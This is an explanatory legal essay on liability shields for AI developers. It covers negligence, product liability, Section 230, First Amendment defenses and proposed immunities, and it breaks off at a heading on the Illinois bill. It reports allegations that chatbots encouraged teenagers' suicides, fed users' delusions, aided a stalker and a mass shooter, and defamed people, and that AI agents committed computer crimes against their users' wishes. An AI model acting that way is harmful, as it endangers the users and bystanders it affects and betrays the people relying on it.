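# Liability shields for AI developers and the case for a constitutional override

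## What is a liability shield, and which law can override it?

A liability shield is a legal rule or contract term that blocks or limits a claim that would otherwise succeed. In the United States, various shields protect vaccine makers, gun manufacturers, nuclear plant operators and websites, and lawmakers are now debating whether developers of artificial intelligence (AI) should have them too. The debate centers on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of the claims at issue are torts, which are civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages.

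Some researchers and heads of AI companies describe future AI systems as an existential danger, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. That raises the question of whether such systems call for an override, a rule that makes a liability shield ineffective for a defined class of claims. An override could be an ordinary statute or a constitutional-level rule, which ordinary legislation cannot repeal.

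Some drafts in Congress would displace state AI laws, while others would make it easier to sue AI developers, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has worked on both kinds. In June 2026 she joined the California Republican Jay Obernolte on a draft that would displace state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In October she released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would both impose a duty of care on AI firms and displace state AI laws.

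### What an injured person has to prove

Tort law applies to AI companies without any special AI statute. The essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls tort liability "ambient", meaning that it always applies unless a law removes it, and no American law protects software in general. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers.

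**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the developer owed her a duty, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her an injury of a kind the law compensates. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that this is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

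Carelessness is usually the hardest part to prove. The claimant must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and Weil points out in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that "don't build the system" does not count. Much of the evidence is in the company's own files. Courts help claimants somewhat by treating a breach of a safety statute or industry standard as strong evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic than most writers about the worst cases. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, he expects the family to find enough evidence to reach a jury, though the expense of finding it lowers what they can get in a settlement. He would let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone.

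Causation can be just as difficult. A victim of bank password theft may never learn that an AI model helped the thief. And negligence law covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against the developer.

**Product liability** focuses on the product a company sold rather than on the company's conduct. Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) defines it as the strict liability of commercial sellers for injuries from foreseeable uses of a product with defective design, manufacturing or accompanying information. But the doctrine also includes tests that closely resemble negligence, and the mix varies by state. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if courts treated software as a product, product liability applies only to commercial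 sale or distribution, so it would not cover harm from a model that a company runs only internally or from a stolen copy. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would settle some of these questions by statute. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, developers would be liable for defective design and failure to warn.

Under **strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities**, people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbor's pet tiger that bites off your hand and rubble from a nearby dynamite blast. The claimant still has to prove that the activity caused her injury, and the court has to accept that the activity is abnormally dangerous. Judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and what it is worth to society.

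The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, wants frontier AI in that class, partly because victims cannot prove choices made privately inside a few laboratories. Courts seldom expand the class, however, and typically refuse to apply the doctrine to dangerous objects that have left the maker's control. Ramakrishnan raises a more basic objection, imagining a model that teaches programming so well that a novice becomes able to break into a crypto wallet. Under a general strict-liability rule, the developer would owe damages for having taught well, a result he thinks virtually every court would reject. This is a strong objection to strict liability for all misuse. It has less force against a narrow rule such as the one Arnold (2023) proposed in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which would cover attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical,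 radiological or nuclear weapons.

All of these are private suits. The injured person decides whether to sue, must prove her own injury and keeps any damages. A regulator or an attorney general acts for the public, can often act on a violation before anyone is hurt, and commonly seeks a court order or a fine paid to the government. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), the AI LEAD Act would let both individuals and state attorneys general sue. An injured person cannot sue to enforce a duty that only an agency can enforce. An immunity from private suits may still allow fines, so the wording of any shield has to be checked for its effect on both private suits and public enforcement.

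### Where each shield stops the claim

An immunity bars a claim altogether. If it plainly applies, the developer can have the case dismissed before the claimant can demand internal documents or reach a jury. The best-known example in technology is Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Whether it covers AI output is disputed.

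A safe harbor is a conditional immunity that a company earns by, for instance, publishing a safety plan. By default, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, obeying the regulations is only evidence of reasonable care, and a jury can still find that the company should have done better. With a safe harbor, compliance becomes a complete defense. Supporters say that regulation and lawsuits together would burden innovation too heavily. But a protected company has less reason to go beyond the rules, which is a particular worry in a field where good safety practice is still being worked out.

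A liability cap limits how much a defendant can be made to pay. It applies at the end of a case, after the claimant has won, when the judge reduces any award above the limit. A cap can also affect whether a case is brought at all, because a lawyer who works for a share of the award may turn down an expensive case if the cap is low.

A disclaimer is a contract term that excludes or limits one party's responsibility to the other. It can defeat a claim by a customer who accepted the terms, but not one by a third party who never did. Developers often pair it with an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's liability. An indemnity leaves the victim's claim intact but changes who ultimately pays. Arnold warned the Senate that wealthy developers could use indemnities to push costs onto smaller firms that have neither the control to prevent harm nor the money to pay for it, and the Future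 of Life Institute makes the same complaint.

Removing a liability shield does not create a claim. If Congress repealed an immunity, the claimant would still have to prove her case under the ordinary law of negligence or product liability.

### Which law outranks which

The source of law that created a shield determines what can remove it. The table lists these sources from weakest to strongest, so each can generally override the ones above it.

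| Source of law | Shield it can give a developer | What can remove that shield |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Disclaimer, indemnity | A judge who refuses to enforce the term, or any source below |
| Common law (judges' rulings, state by state) | A ruling that the developer owed no duty | A later ruling, or any source below |
| State statute | Immunity, safe harbor, cap | Repeal by the state legislature, or any source below |
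| State constitution | Seldom a shield; more often a limit on state shields | A state amendment, or either source below |
| Federal statute | Immunity, cap, displacement of state claims | Repeal by Congress, or the federal constitution |
| Federal constitution | Free-speech defense | A national amendment, or a new reading by the Supreme Court |

This ranking usually holds. In 2025, California passed a statute that stops defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. State constitutions rank above state statutes, and many contain a right-to-remedy clause, which guarantees that courts are open and injuries have a legal remedy. State judges have sometimes used these clauses to strike down state immunities and caps. The ranking does have exceptions. For example, an arbitration clause is only a contract term, but a federal statute protects it from hostile state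 law.

A state constitution cannot override a federal immunity. The Supremacy Clause of the United States Constitution makes federal law supreme over anything in "the Constitution or Laws of any State". Justia's *National Supremacy*, an annotated guide to the clause, notes that the Supreme Court had applied it to both state constitutional and statutory provisions, in a dispute over a treaty, before John Marshall became chief justice in 1801. A federal statute granting immunity must fall within the powers that the Constitution gives Congress, but those include regulating interstate commerce, and companies sell AI models across state lines.

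Even if all fifty states wrote a right to sue AI developers into their constitutions, one valid federal statute granting immunity would override those provisions. But Congress could repeal that statute the same way it passed it, with a majority in each house and the president's signature.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into two main types. Preemption is express when a federal statute contains words that displace state law. It is implied when courts infer it, either because federal regulation fills a whole field, such as nuclear safety, or because state law conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists when nobody could obey both laws. Courts can also find one on a much looser basis, when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve, even if a company could comply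 with both.

The looser test can create a shield that no statute spells out. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety regulation displaced a state tort claim, even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover such claims and the statute also had a savings clause, a provision that preserves other laws or claims from displacement. In principle, a presumption against preemption protects the states' traditional powers, including tort law. The Congressional Research Service finds that the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision the lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies to express preemption clauses.

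The wording of a savings clause therefore matters a great deal, a point also stressed in a one-page guide from Duke University (2022). Arnold asked Congress to put one in any federal AI law. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from 2026, would preempt certain state AI rules but also includes a general savings clause. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) suggests that this clause may leave substantial room for general state laws such as consumer protection. To tell whether a federal AI bill would shield developers from tort claims, one has to read its preemption and savings clauses together.

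### Three meanings of a constitutional-level rule

People who call for a constitutional rule on AI liability could mean any of three things, and they differ enormously in reach.

A national amendment would bind everyone, including Congress, so it could void existing federal immunities and forbid new ones. It is also the hardest to get, because the usual route requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states.

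A state amendment is far easier to pass, often requiring just a legislative proposal and a popular vote. It would bind that state's legislature and judges. It could end state immunities and caps on claims under that state's law, but it could not override a federal immunity.

The remaining possibility is that a court, without any new text, interprets an existing right, such as due process or a state right-to-remedy clause, as forbidding a particular shield. A state supreme court can strike down a state cap under its state's constitution, but courts can strike down a federal cap only under the federal constitution. Legislatures cannot repeal such rulings by ordinary vote, but later judges can abandon them.

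### A bystander sues

A hypothetical case shows how the layers interact. A small company sells a coding assistant that runs on a frontier developer's model. An attacker uses the assistant to find a flaw in a hospital's control systems and cuts the power to its dialysis ward. One patient survives with permanent heart damage and $6 million in losses. She has never used either company's software. The attacker is in prison and has no money, so she sues the developer in state court for releasing the model without reasonable safeguards.

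The developer first points to its contract with the small company, which disclaims all responsibility and contains an indemnity that will matter later. The disclaimer doesn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it.

Next, under the common law, the developer argues that the attacker's crime was an intervening cause, an act by someone else that breaks the causal chain between the developer's conduct and the injury. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to accept that argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable. That helps the patient, because AI companies have warned about misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international scientific assessment of AI safety, also report growing evidence that malicious actors use AI tools in real cyberattacks. But some courts have refused on public policy grounds to hold gun makers liable even for foreseeable misuse,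 and a judge could do the same here. The patient would then have no claim for a shield to block, so an override would not help her. She would need a later court to change the rule, or a state or federal statute that makes developers liable for failing to prevent such attacks.

Even if she gets past that, the state has a safe harbor for developers that publish a safety plan, and this developer published one. The legislature could repeal the safe harbor, voters could amend the state constitution to bar it, or Congress could override it. Repeal would probably not help her, because courts presume that a new statute applies only to later events. Her best hope is that a state judge finds that the safe harbor violates a right-to-remedy clause.

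The judge does, and the jury awards the full $6 million. A state cap then limits the award to $1 million. The same laws that could remove the safe harbor could remove the cap, but if the cap stands, the patient gets $5 million less than the jury awarded. The developer then uses its indemnity to make the small company cover the $1 million. If the small company can pay, the developer loses only its legal fees. A court could refuse to enforce the indemnity, and a statute could ban such terms.

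Change one fact. Congress has passed a law that bars state tort claims against frontier developers when a third party misuses a model. The patient's victory over the safe harbor is now worthless, and so would be any amendment to the state constitution. She needs Congress to repeal the immunity, a federal court to hold it unconstitutional, or a national amendment. (In a real case the developer's lawyers would start here, because a federal immunity could end the suit before the patient had seen a single internal document.)

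Even if Congress had never passed that law, the developer might still argue that the model's output is speech and that the First Amendment forbids damages for it. Congress cannot remove that defense by statute, so it would stand unless the courts rejected it or the country amended its constitution.

### Catastrophic harm and existential harm

If the attack instead hit 400 patients, each with the same losses, the total would be $2.4 billion. That is well above the threshold for catastrophic harm in many AI bills, which is typically at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The courts would be open, and survivors and the families of the dead could sue. Every shield in the example would matter more than before, because each would determine who bears a loss in the billions.

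At this scale, a company's ability to pay also limits what liability can do. A company that cannot pay the damages it owes is judgment-proof, and raising the potential award beyond what it can pay gives it no further reason to be careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes find ways to restrict liability they regard as "enormous" or "indeterminate". *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that the worst cross-border AI harms would exceed any single state's capacity to remedy them. These are serious problems of collection and compensation, but insurance or a public fund could ease them.

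As Weil observes, no lawsuit can follow human extinction. A permanent loss of human control would also prevent lawsuits if the courts had lost their power. An override that applied only to existential harm might therefore never apply to a case anyone could file. To have any effect, it would have to work earlier, through claims over smaller harms or duties that bind developers before the disaster.

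## What protects AI developers from lawsuits today?

Congress has never passed a liability shield for AI developers. A developer sued over what a model wrote or did has to look for protection in laws made for other purposes. The two main candidates are Section 230, which Congress wrote for websites, and the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Two narrower rules protect companies that supply the government or sell anti-terrorism technology.

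### How Section 230 works

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". In the usual example, which Brown gives in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, someone who defames a person on Facebook is responsible for the post, and Meta is not. The statute blocks private suits and civil enforcement by states, but not federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims.

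A Mondaq article on a 2026 Massachusetts case against Meta sets out the three-part test a company must pass to get this immunity. First, the company must provide or use an interactive computer service. That term covers systems that give many users access to a server, so a chatbot running on its developer's machines probably qualifies. A model that people download and run on their own computers fits less easily.

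The statute also applies only when the claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker, so it may not cover a complaint about how the company designed its product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let them sue because their complaint about the feature did not depend on anyone's message.

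Finally, the information must come from somebody else, which is a problem for generative AI. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, 2026). Because of the words "in part", a company that helped to create a piece of content may count as a provider alongside someone else. Under a test that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, adopted in 2008, the company must have contributed materially to whatever makes the content unlawful, so correcting a user's spelling is not enough.

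### Who provided the words?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about her neighbor, and it invents a criminal record for him. The user supplied only a name, and no website contained the accusation. Under the plain wording of Section 230, the developer is at least partly responsible for creating the accusation. Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who co-wrote the law, agrees that it would not protect the company, according to Brown. The law professor Eugene Volokh takes the same view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same in a non-binding remark at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

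On the other side, the law professors Jess Miers and Eric Goldman emphasize the user's role in inducing the output. Their argument is strongest when the user asks for the unlawful content. Someone who tells a chatbot to write that his neighbor is a thief has supplied the accusation, and the model has supplied only the wording.

Developers could also argue that a model merely remixes what other people wrote in its training data. The statute gives this argument some support, because its definitions include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Courts have also protected automated summaries. In 2016 a federal appeals court sided with Google after its search page ran together fragments of two court listings and seemed to link a man to a crime against a child.

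Robby Starbuck, an activist, is suing Google over a chatbot's statements about him. In a Daily Journal article, a lawyer for Starbuck responds to the remix argument by saying that a chatbot had nothing to remix if the false information didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. That seems right for invented facts, but it is less convincing when a model closely paraphrases a real web page.

So the immunity is most plausible when the model adds the least information of its own. A developer whose model repeats a published recipe for a toxin can reasonably argue that someone else provided the information. That argument is much weaker if the model works out the steps that the recipe left out, which is also more dangerous.

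### What courts have decided

The closest rulings so far concern advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they had lost money to scam Facebook and Instagram advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new promotional text and images from an advertiser's message. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had inspired the language but that it was "still the creation of Meta".

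On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, Seeborg dismissed a suit over the same kind of fraud. Those plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements, and Section 230 protects a company that distributes other people's content. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) treats *Bouck* as a sign that the statute may seldom apply to new material that a model generates. But Seeborg's ruling in *Bouck* addressed only the allegations, and he left it to later proceedings to decide how much Meta had actually contributed.

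The *Bouck* plaintiffs overcame one federal shield by arguing that Meta had helped write the advertisements, but they then lost under another. In June, Seeborg held that if Meta had helped, the suit was about Meta's own false statements in connection with a sale of securities, and a 1998 federal statute bars many such suits under state law. In July, another judge in the same district followed his ruling in two similar cases.

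Section 230 immunity may still cover other uses of AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide for platforms, cites a 2024 ruling that a website does not lose this protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. The firm says it is still an open question whether Section 230 covers AI output that evaluates or transforms user content, and that courts will soon face it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a lawyers' article that finds courts increasingly reluctant to grant the immunity early in a case when plaintiffs allege that AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content.

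Section 230 is also weakening outside AI. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's claims over Instagram's design go forward. According to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), the decision severely limits the statute in that state and may eliminate it. Goldman, who writes the blog, has long defended Section 230, so he may overestimate how far other judges will follow the decision.

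In August the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it the immunity. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), a post on Deeplinks, the blog of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns of long and costly lawsuits as a result. If a company has to wait until after trial to appeal, it has already handed over its documents and paid its lawyers.

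AI companies have seldom made Section 230 their main defense. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), another law firm's review, finds that many disputes over conversational AI depend on claims that don't involve the statute. Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, did not rely on Section 230 when it moved to dismiss a wrongful-death suit, and neither did Google when it moved to dismiss Starbuck's suit. In 2025, OpenAI did list the statute among its defenses to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, but listing a defense in an answer only keeps it available for later.

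An ordinary vote of Congress could remove whatever protection Section 230 gives AI developers, and members have introduced bills to repeal or narrow the law.

### The free-speech defense

Section 230 and First Amendment defenses can conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court considered the death of a child who had seen a dangerous "challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm recommended. The court reasoned that Section 230 did not cover the recommendations because they were TikTok's own expression. Other courts disagree. If the court's reasoning holds, a company that calls its chatbot's output its own speech gives up the Section 230 argument that someone else provided it. The two defenses don't conflict entirely, because the First Amendment also protects people who receive speech.

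The First Amendment restrains only the government, but it also limits private lawsuits because a court that orders someone to pay damages is part of the government. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), holding that a public official suing for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Courts later extended the rule to other public figures.

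The Constitution blocks some claims altogether. In 1988 a California appeals court threw out a suit by parents whose son had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. But the protection doesn't cover fraud, true threats or incitement to imminent lawless action, and it doesn't always cover instructions for crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after a reader had followed it and murdered three people. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, a concession an AI company would not make.

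### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known test of this defense for AI began with the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. Setzer had spent months talking to invented personalities on the app Character.AI, especially one modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary for law students, his therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. His parents took away his phone. Five days later, in February 2024, he found it and asked the character whether she wanted him to come home to her. The chatbot replied yes, and moments later he killed himself.

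His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had a license to the company's technology. She alleged that Character Technologies had programmed its chatbots to present themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Her claims included negligence, product liability and wrongful death.

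Character Technologies made two free-speech arguments in its motion, according to the think tank AEI. First, it cited a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful media, including claims that a work had driven a minor to suicide. Second, it argued that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech, partly because she wanted a court order that would fundamentally change the chatbots. The company also argued that product liability law did not apply because its app was a service.

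On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". She found that the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech.

Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions that users encountered in it. Garcia could therefore use product liability law to argue that the company had built the app badly, but not that a chatbot's message was itself a defect. In practice the two are hard to separate, since designing a chatbot consists largely of deciding what it will say.

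Conway declined to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech. She could have returned to the issue with more evidence, and even a finding that it was speech would have left open whether the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims. Headlines made the ruling sound broader than it was. One article was titled *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, and the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) went further.

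Supporters of the free-speech defense were unhappy that the judge had put off the question. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that a chatbot communicates through words and that the ruling was wrong. The free-speech group FIRE filed a brief supporting an early appeal. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis cursory and notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at that stage. The critics are right that a speech protection that arrives only after years of litigation may come too late to prevent self-censorship. But ruling for the company at the outset would have shielded a new kind of product before anyone had examined how it worked.

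The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury heard the case or an appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other judges do not have to follow.

### How far free speech could reach

The case for some First Amendment protection is fairly strong. A person who asks a chatbot about politics or medicine is seeking information, and a law that punished the developer for unwelcome political answers would censor what that person could read. It would be strange if the First Amendment offered no protection against such a law merely because software wrote the answers. The Supreme Court has already held that video games are protected speech, even though the player helps determine what happens.

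The free-speech defense should be weaker when a model acts, for example by breaking into a hospital's network. A human hacker would not be excused because he did it by typing commands. Code falls between speech and action. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld a ban on posting code that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the ban targeted what the code did. By the same reasoning, a court could hold a developer liable for malware that its model wrote without punishing anyone for an idea.

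Many existential-risk scenarios involve AI systems that act on their own, so the First Amendment may matter less there than in a suit over a chatbot's conversation with a teenager. Cases in which a model explains something to a person who then commits a crime are harder, because an explanation of how a virus spreads, for example, looks like speech whether a student or a terrorist reads it.

Where the First Amendment applies, neither a statute nor a state constitutional amendment, such as one on AI speech proposed in Minnesota, can remove its protection. Congress could repeal Section 230, but it could not make an unconstitutional damages award valid by declaring that AI output is a product. Legislatures can still write laws that avoid this problem, for instance by requiring age checks or security testing instead of penalizing particular answers. Judges would then decide whether those laws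 regulate conduct or speech.

### Two shields for government suppliers

The government contractor defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned because the escape hatch opened outward and water pressure held it shut. When his father sued the manufacturer, the Supreme Court held that federal law can displace such a claim, even without a statute to that effect. The government had approved the design, and the Court did not want state juries to second-guess it.

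A manufacturer must meet three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the manufacturer must have warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

An ordinary commercial chatbot would fail the first condition. The Court reasoned that when an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens. The same applies when an agency buys access to a model that anyone else can buy. If a model that the Pentagon ordered to its own detailed specifications killed a bystander, the developer would have a stronger case for using the defense.

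The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology. Congress passed it after the September 11 attacks because it feared that companies would not sell security products if another attack could bankrupt them. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which can grant two levels of protection. For claims arising from an act of terrorism, the lower level caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry and rules out punitive damages. The higher level adds a presumption that the government contractor defense applies. A claimant can defeat that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in the information it gave the department.

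Some AI products have SAFETY Act protection. The Department of Homeland Security has approved ZeroEyes's software, a specialized security tool that scans camera footage for guns. The developer of a general-purpose model would need the department's approval for that model before it could claim the protection, even if a terrorist had misused the model. The protection would cover only claims arising from terrorism. OpenAI's reported defenses in the main suits against it include neither the Act nor the government contractor defense.

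### The private suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces the largest group of cases. In early 2026, California's court system grouped suits over ChatGPT from several counties as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) counted ten in the first batch, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counted twelve. The suits concern GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and a San Francisco court will handle them together before trial, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs.

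In the Raine family's suit, the parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged and helped their son to kill himself. In its answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused ChatGPT, in breach of terms that barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. A dead user's family may have to contest such terms, whereas a victim who never used the product would not have accepted them.

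In another of the coordinated cases, the victim was not the user. Suzanne Adams's son, a former tech worker, killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The son's estate has filed its own federal suit, which OpenAI failed to stop, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Courts have sometimes acted quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her by generating false clinical reports about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept the man's account locked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs within days. An immunity that ended the case at the start could have prevented her lawyers from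 getting those logs.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14 alone. Five came from private plaintiffs, including a proposed class action over the collection of children's data.

The suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University give the clearest view of OpenAI's legal strategy. The gunman killed two people and wounded six. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on what ammunition to use and on where and when he would find the most victims. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* lists negligence, defective design and failure to warn among her claims. Her lawyers argued from the start that Section 230 should not apply.

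OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss three such suits. It says it could not have known what the FSU gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). OpenAI has raised the First Amendment as well, but the widow in the shooting suit says it cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

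### The suits by states

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The state claims that they misled consumers about safety, and it asks the court to declare them a public nuisance, a legal label for conduct that harms the community at large. The reported dispute so far has been mostly about which court should hear the case. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved the case to federal court and that a federal judge sent it back in September. That ruling did not address whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

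Two weeks later Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is under way. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. This request is much more ambitious than one for damages for a past injury, because granting it would restrict how a frontier developer builds its next model before that model had harmed anyone.

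On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main allegation is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The complaints give examples of ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping with violence or suicide. They also cite the danger of AI agents committing computer crimes against their users' wishes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The October coverage came too early to report any formal defense in court.

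The states' central claim concerns what OpenAI itself said about its products, so Section 230, which covers information provided by someone else, should not apply. The First Amendment gives OpenAI little help either, because it does not protect misleading advertising. But if OpenAI's statements were vague or true, the states could lose even without a shield.

### Little immunity, but hard cases to win

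AI developers can win lawsuits without immunity, as OpenAI did in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation, and in 2024 a Georgia judge refused to dismiss the case, so OpenAI had to exchange evidence with him. In May 2025 she ruled for the company on the merits, without a trial. She found that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT warned users about errors, and that OpenAI's work to reduce such errors counted against any finding of negligence.

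Starbuck has done better so far. He says that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of rape and child abuse, among other things, and that Google did nothing after he complained. In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google relied on *Walters* and its own warnings to users, but she would not consider the warnings without evidence of who had seen them. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed, which helped Starbuck a great deal. He claims that the chatbot produced a response saying it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and Adams accepted for now that this might be true. She also noted that he may struggle to prove that anyone else received the statements.

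AI developers therefore have almost no established general immunity from lawsuits. Section 230 probably doesn't cover text that a model invents, and the rules that protect government suppliers apply in few situations. The First Amendment might protect a good deal of chatbot output, but no appeals court has ruled on this yet.

Most of the obstacles in the current suits are also not shields. When OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn, or that ChatGPT isn't a product, it is denying that the plaintiffs ever had a valid claim. Of its reported arguments in the Florida State cases, only the First Amendment defense would block an otherwise valid claim. Overriding statutory immunities would leave all of these arguments in place. To help the widow, Congress or the Florida legislature would have to create a duty or declare ChatGPT a product, and OpenAI could still raise the First Amendment defense.

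## What new shields have been proposed for AI developers?

The most direct proposal to give AI developers their own immunity was Illinois Senate Bill 3444 (SB 3444), which State Senator Bill Cunningham filed on February 4, 2026. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for some of the largest disasters their models could cause. OpenAI supported the bill, Anthropic opposed it, and it stalled in committee. In Congress, one bill would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools. Other federal proposals would displace state AI laws and, depending on their wording, might also block lawsuits.

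### The terms of the Illinois bill

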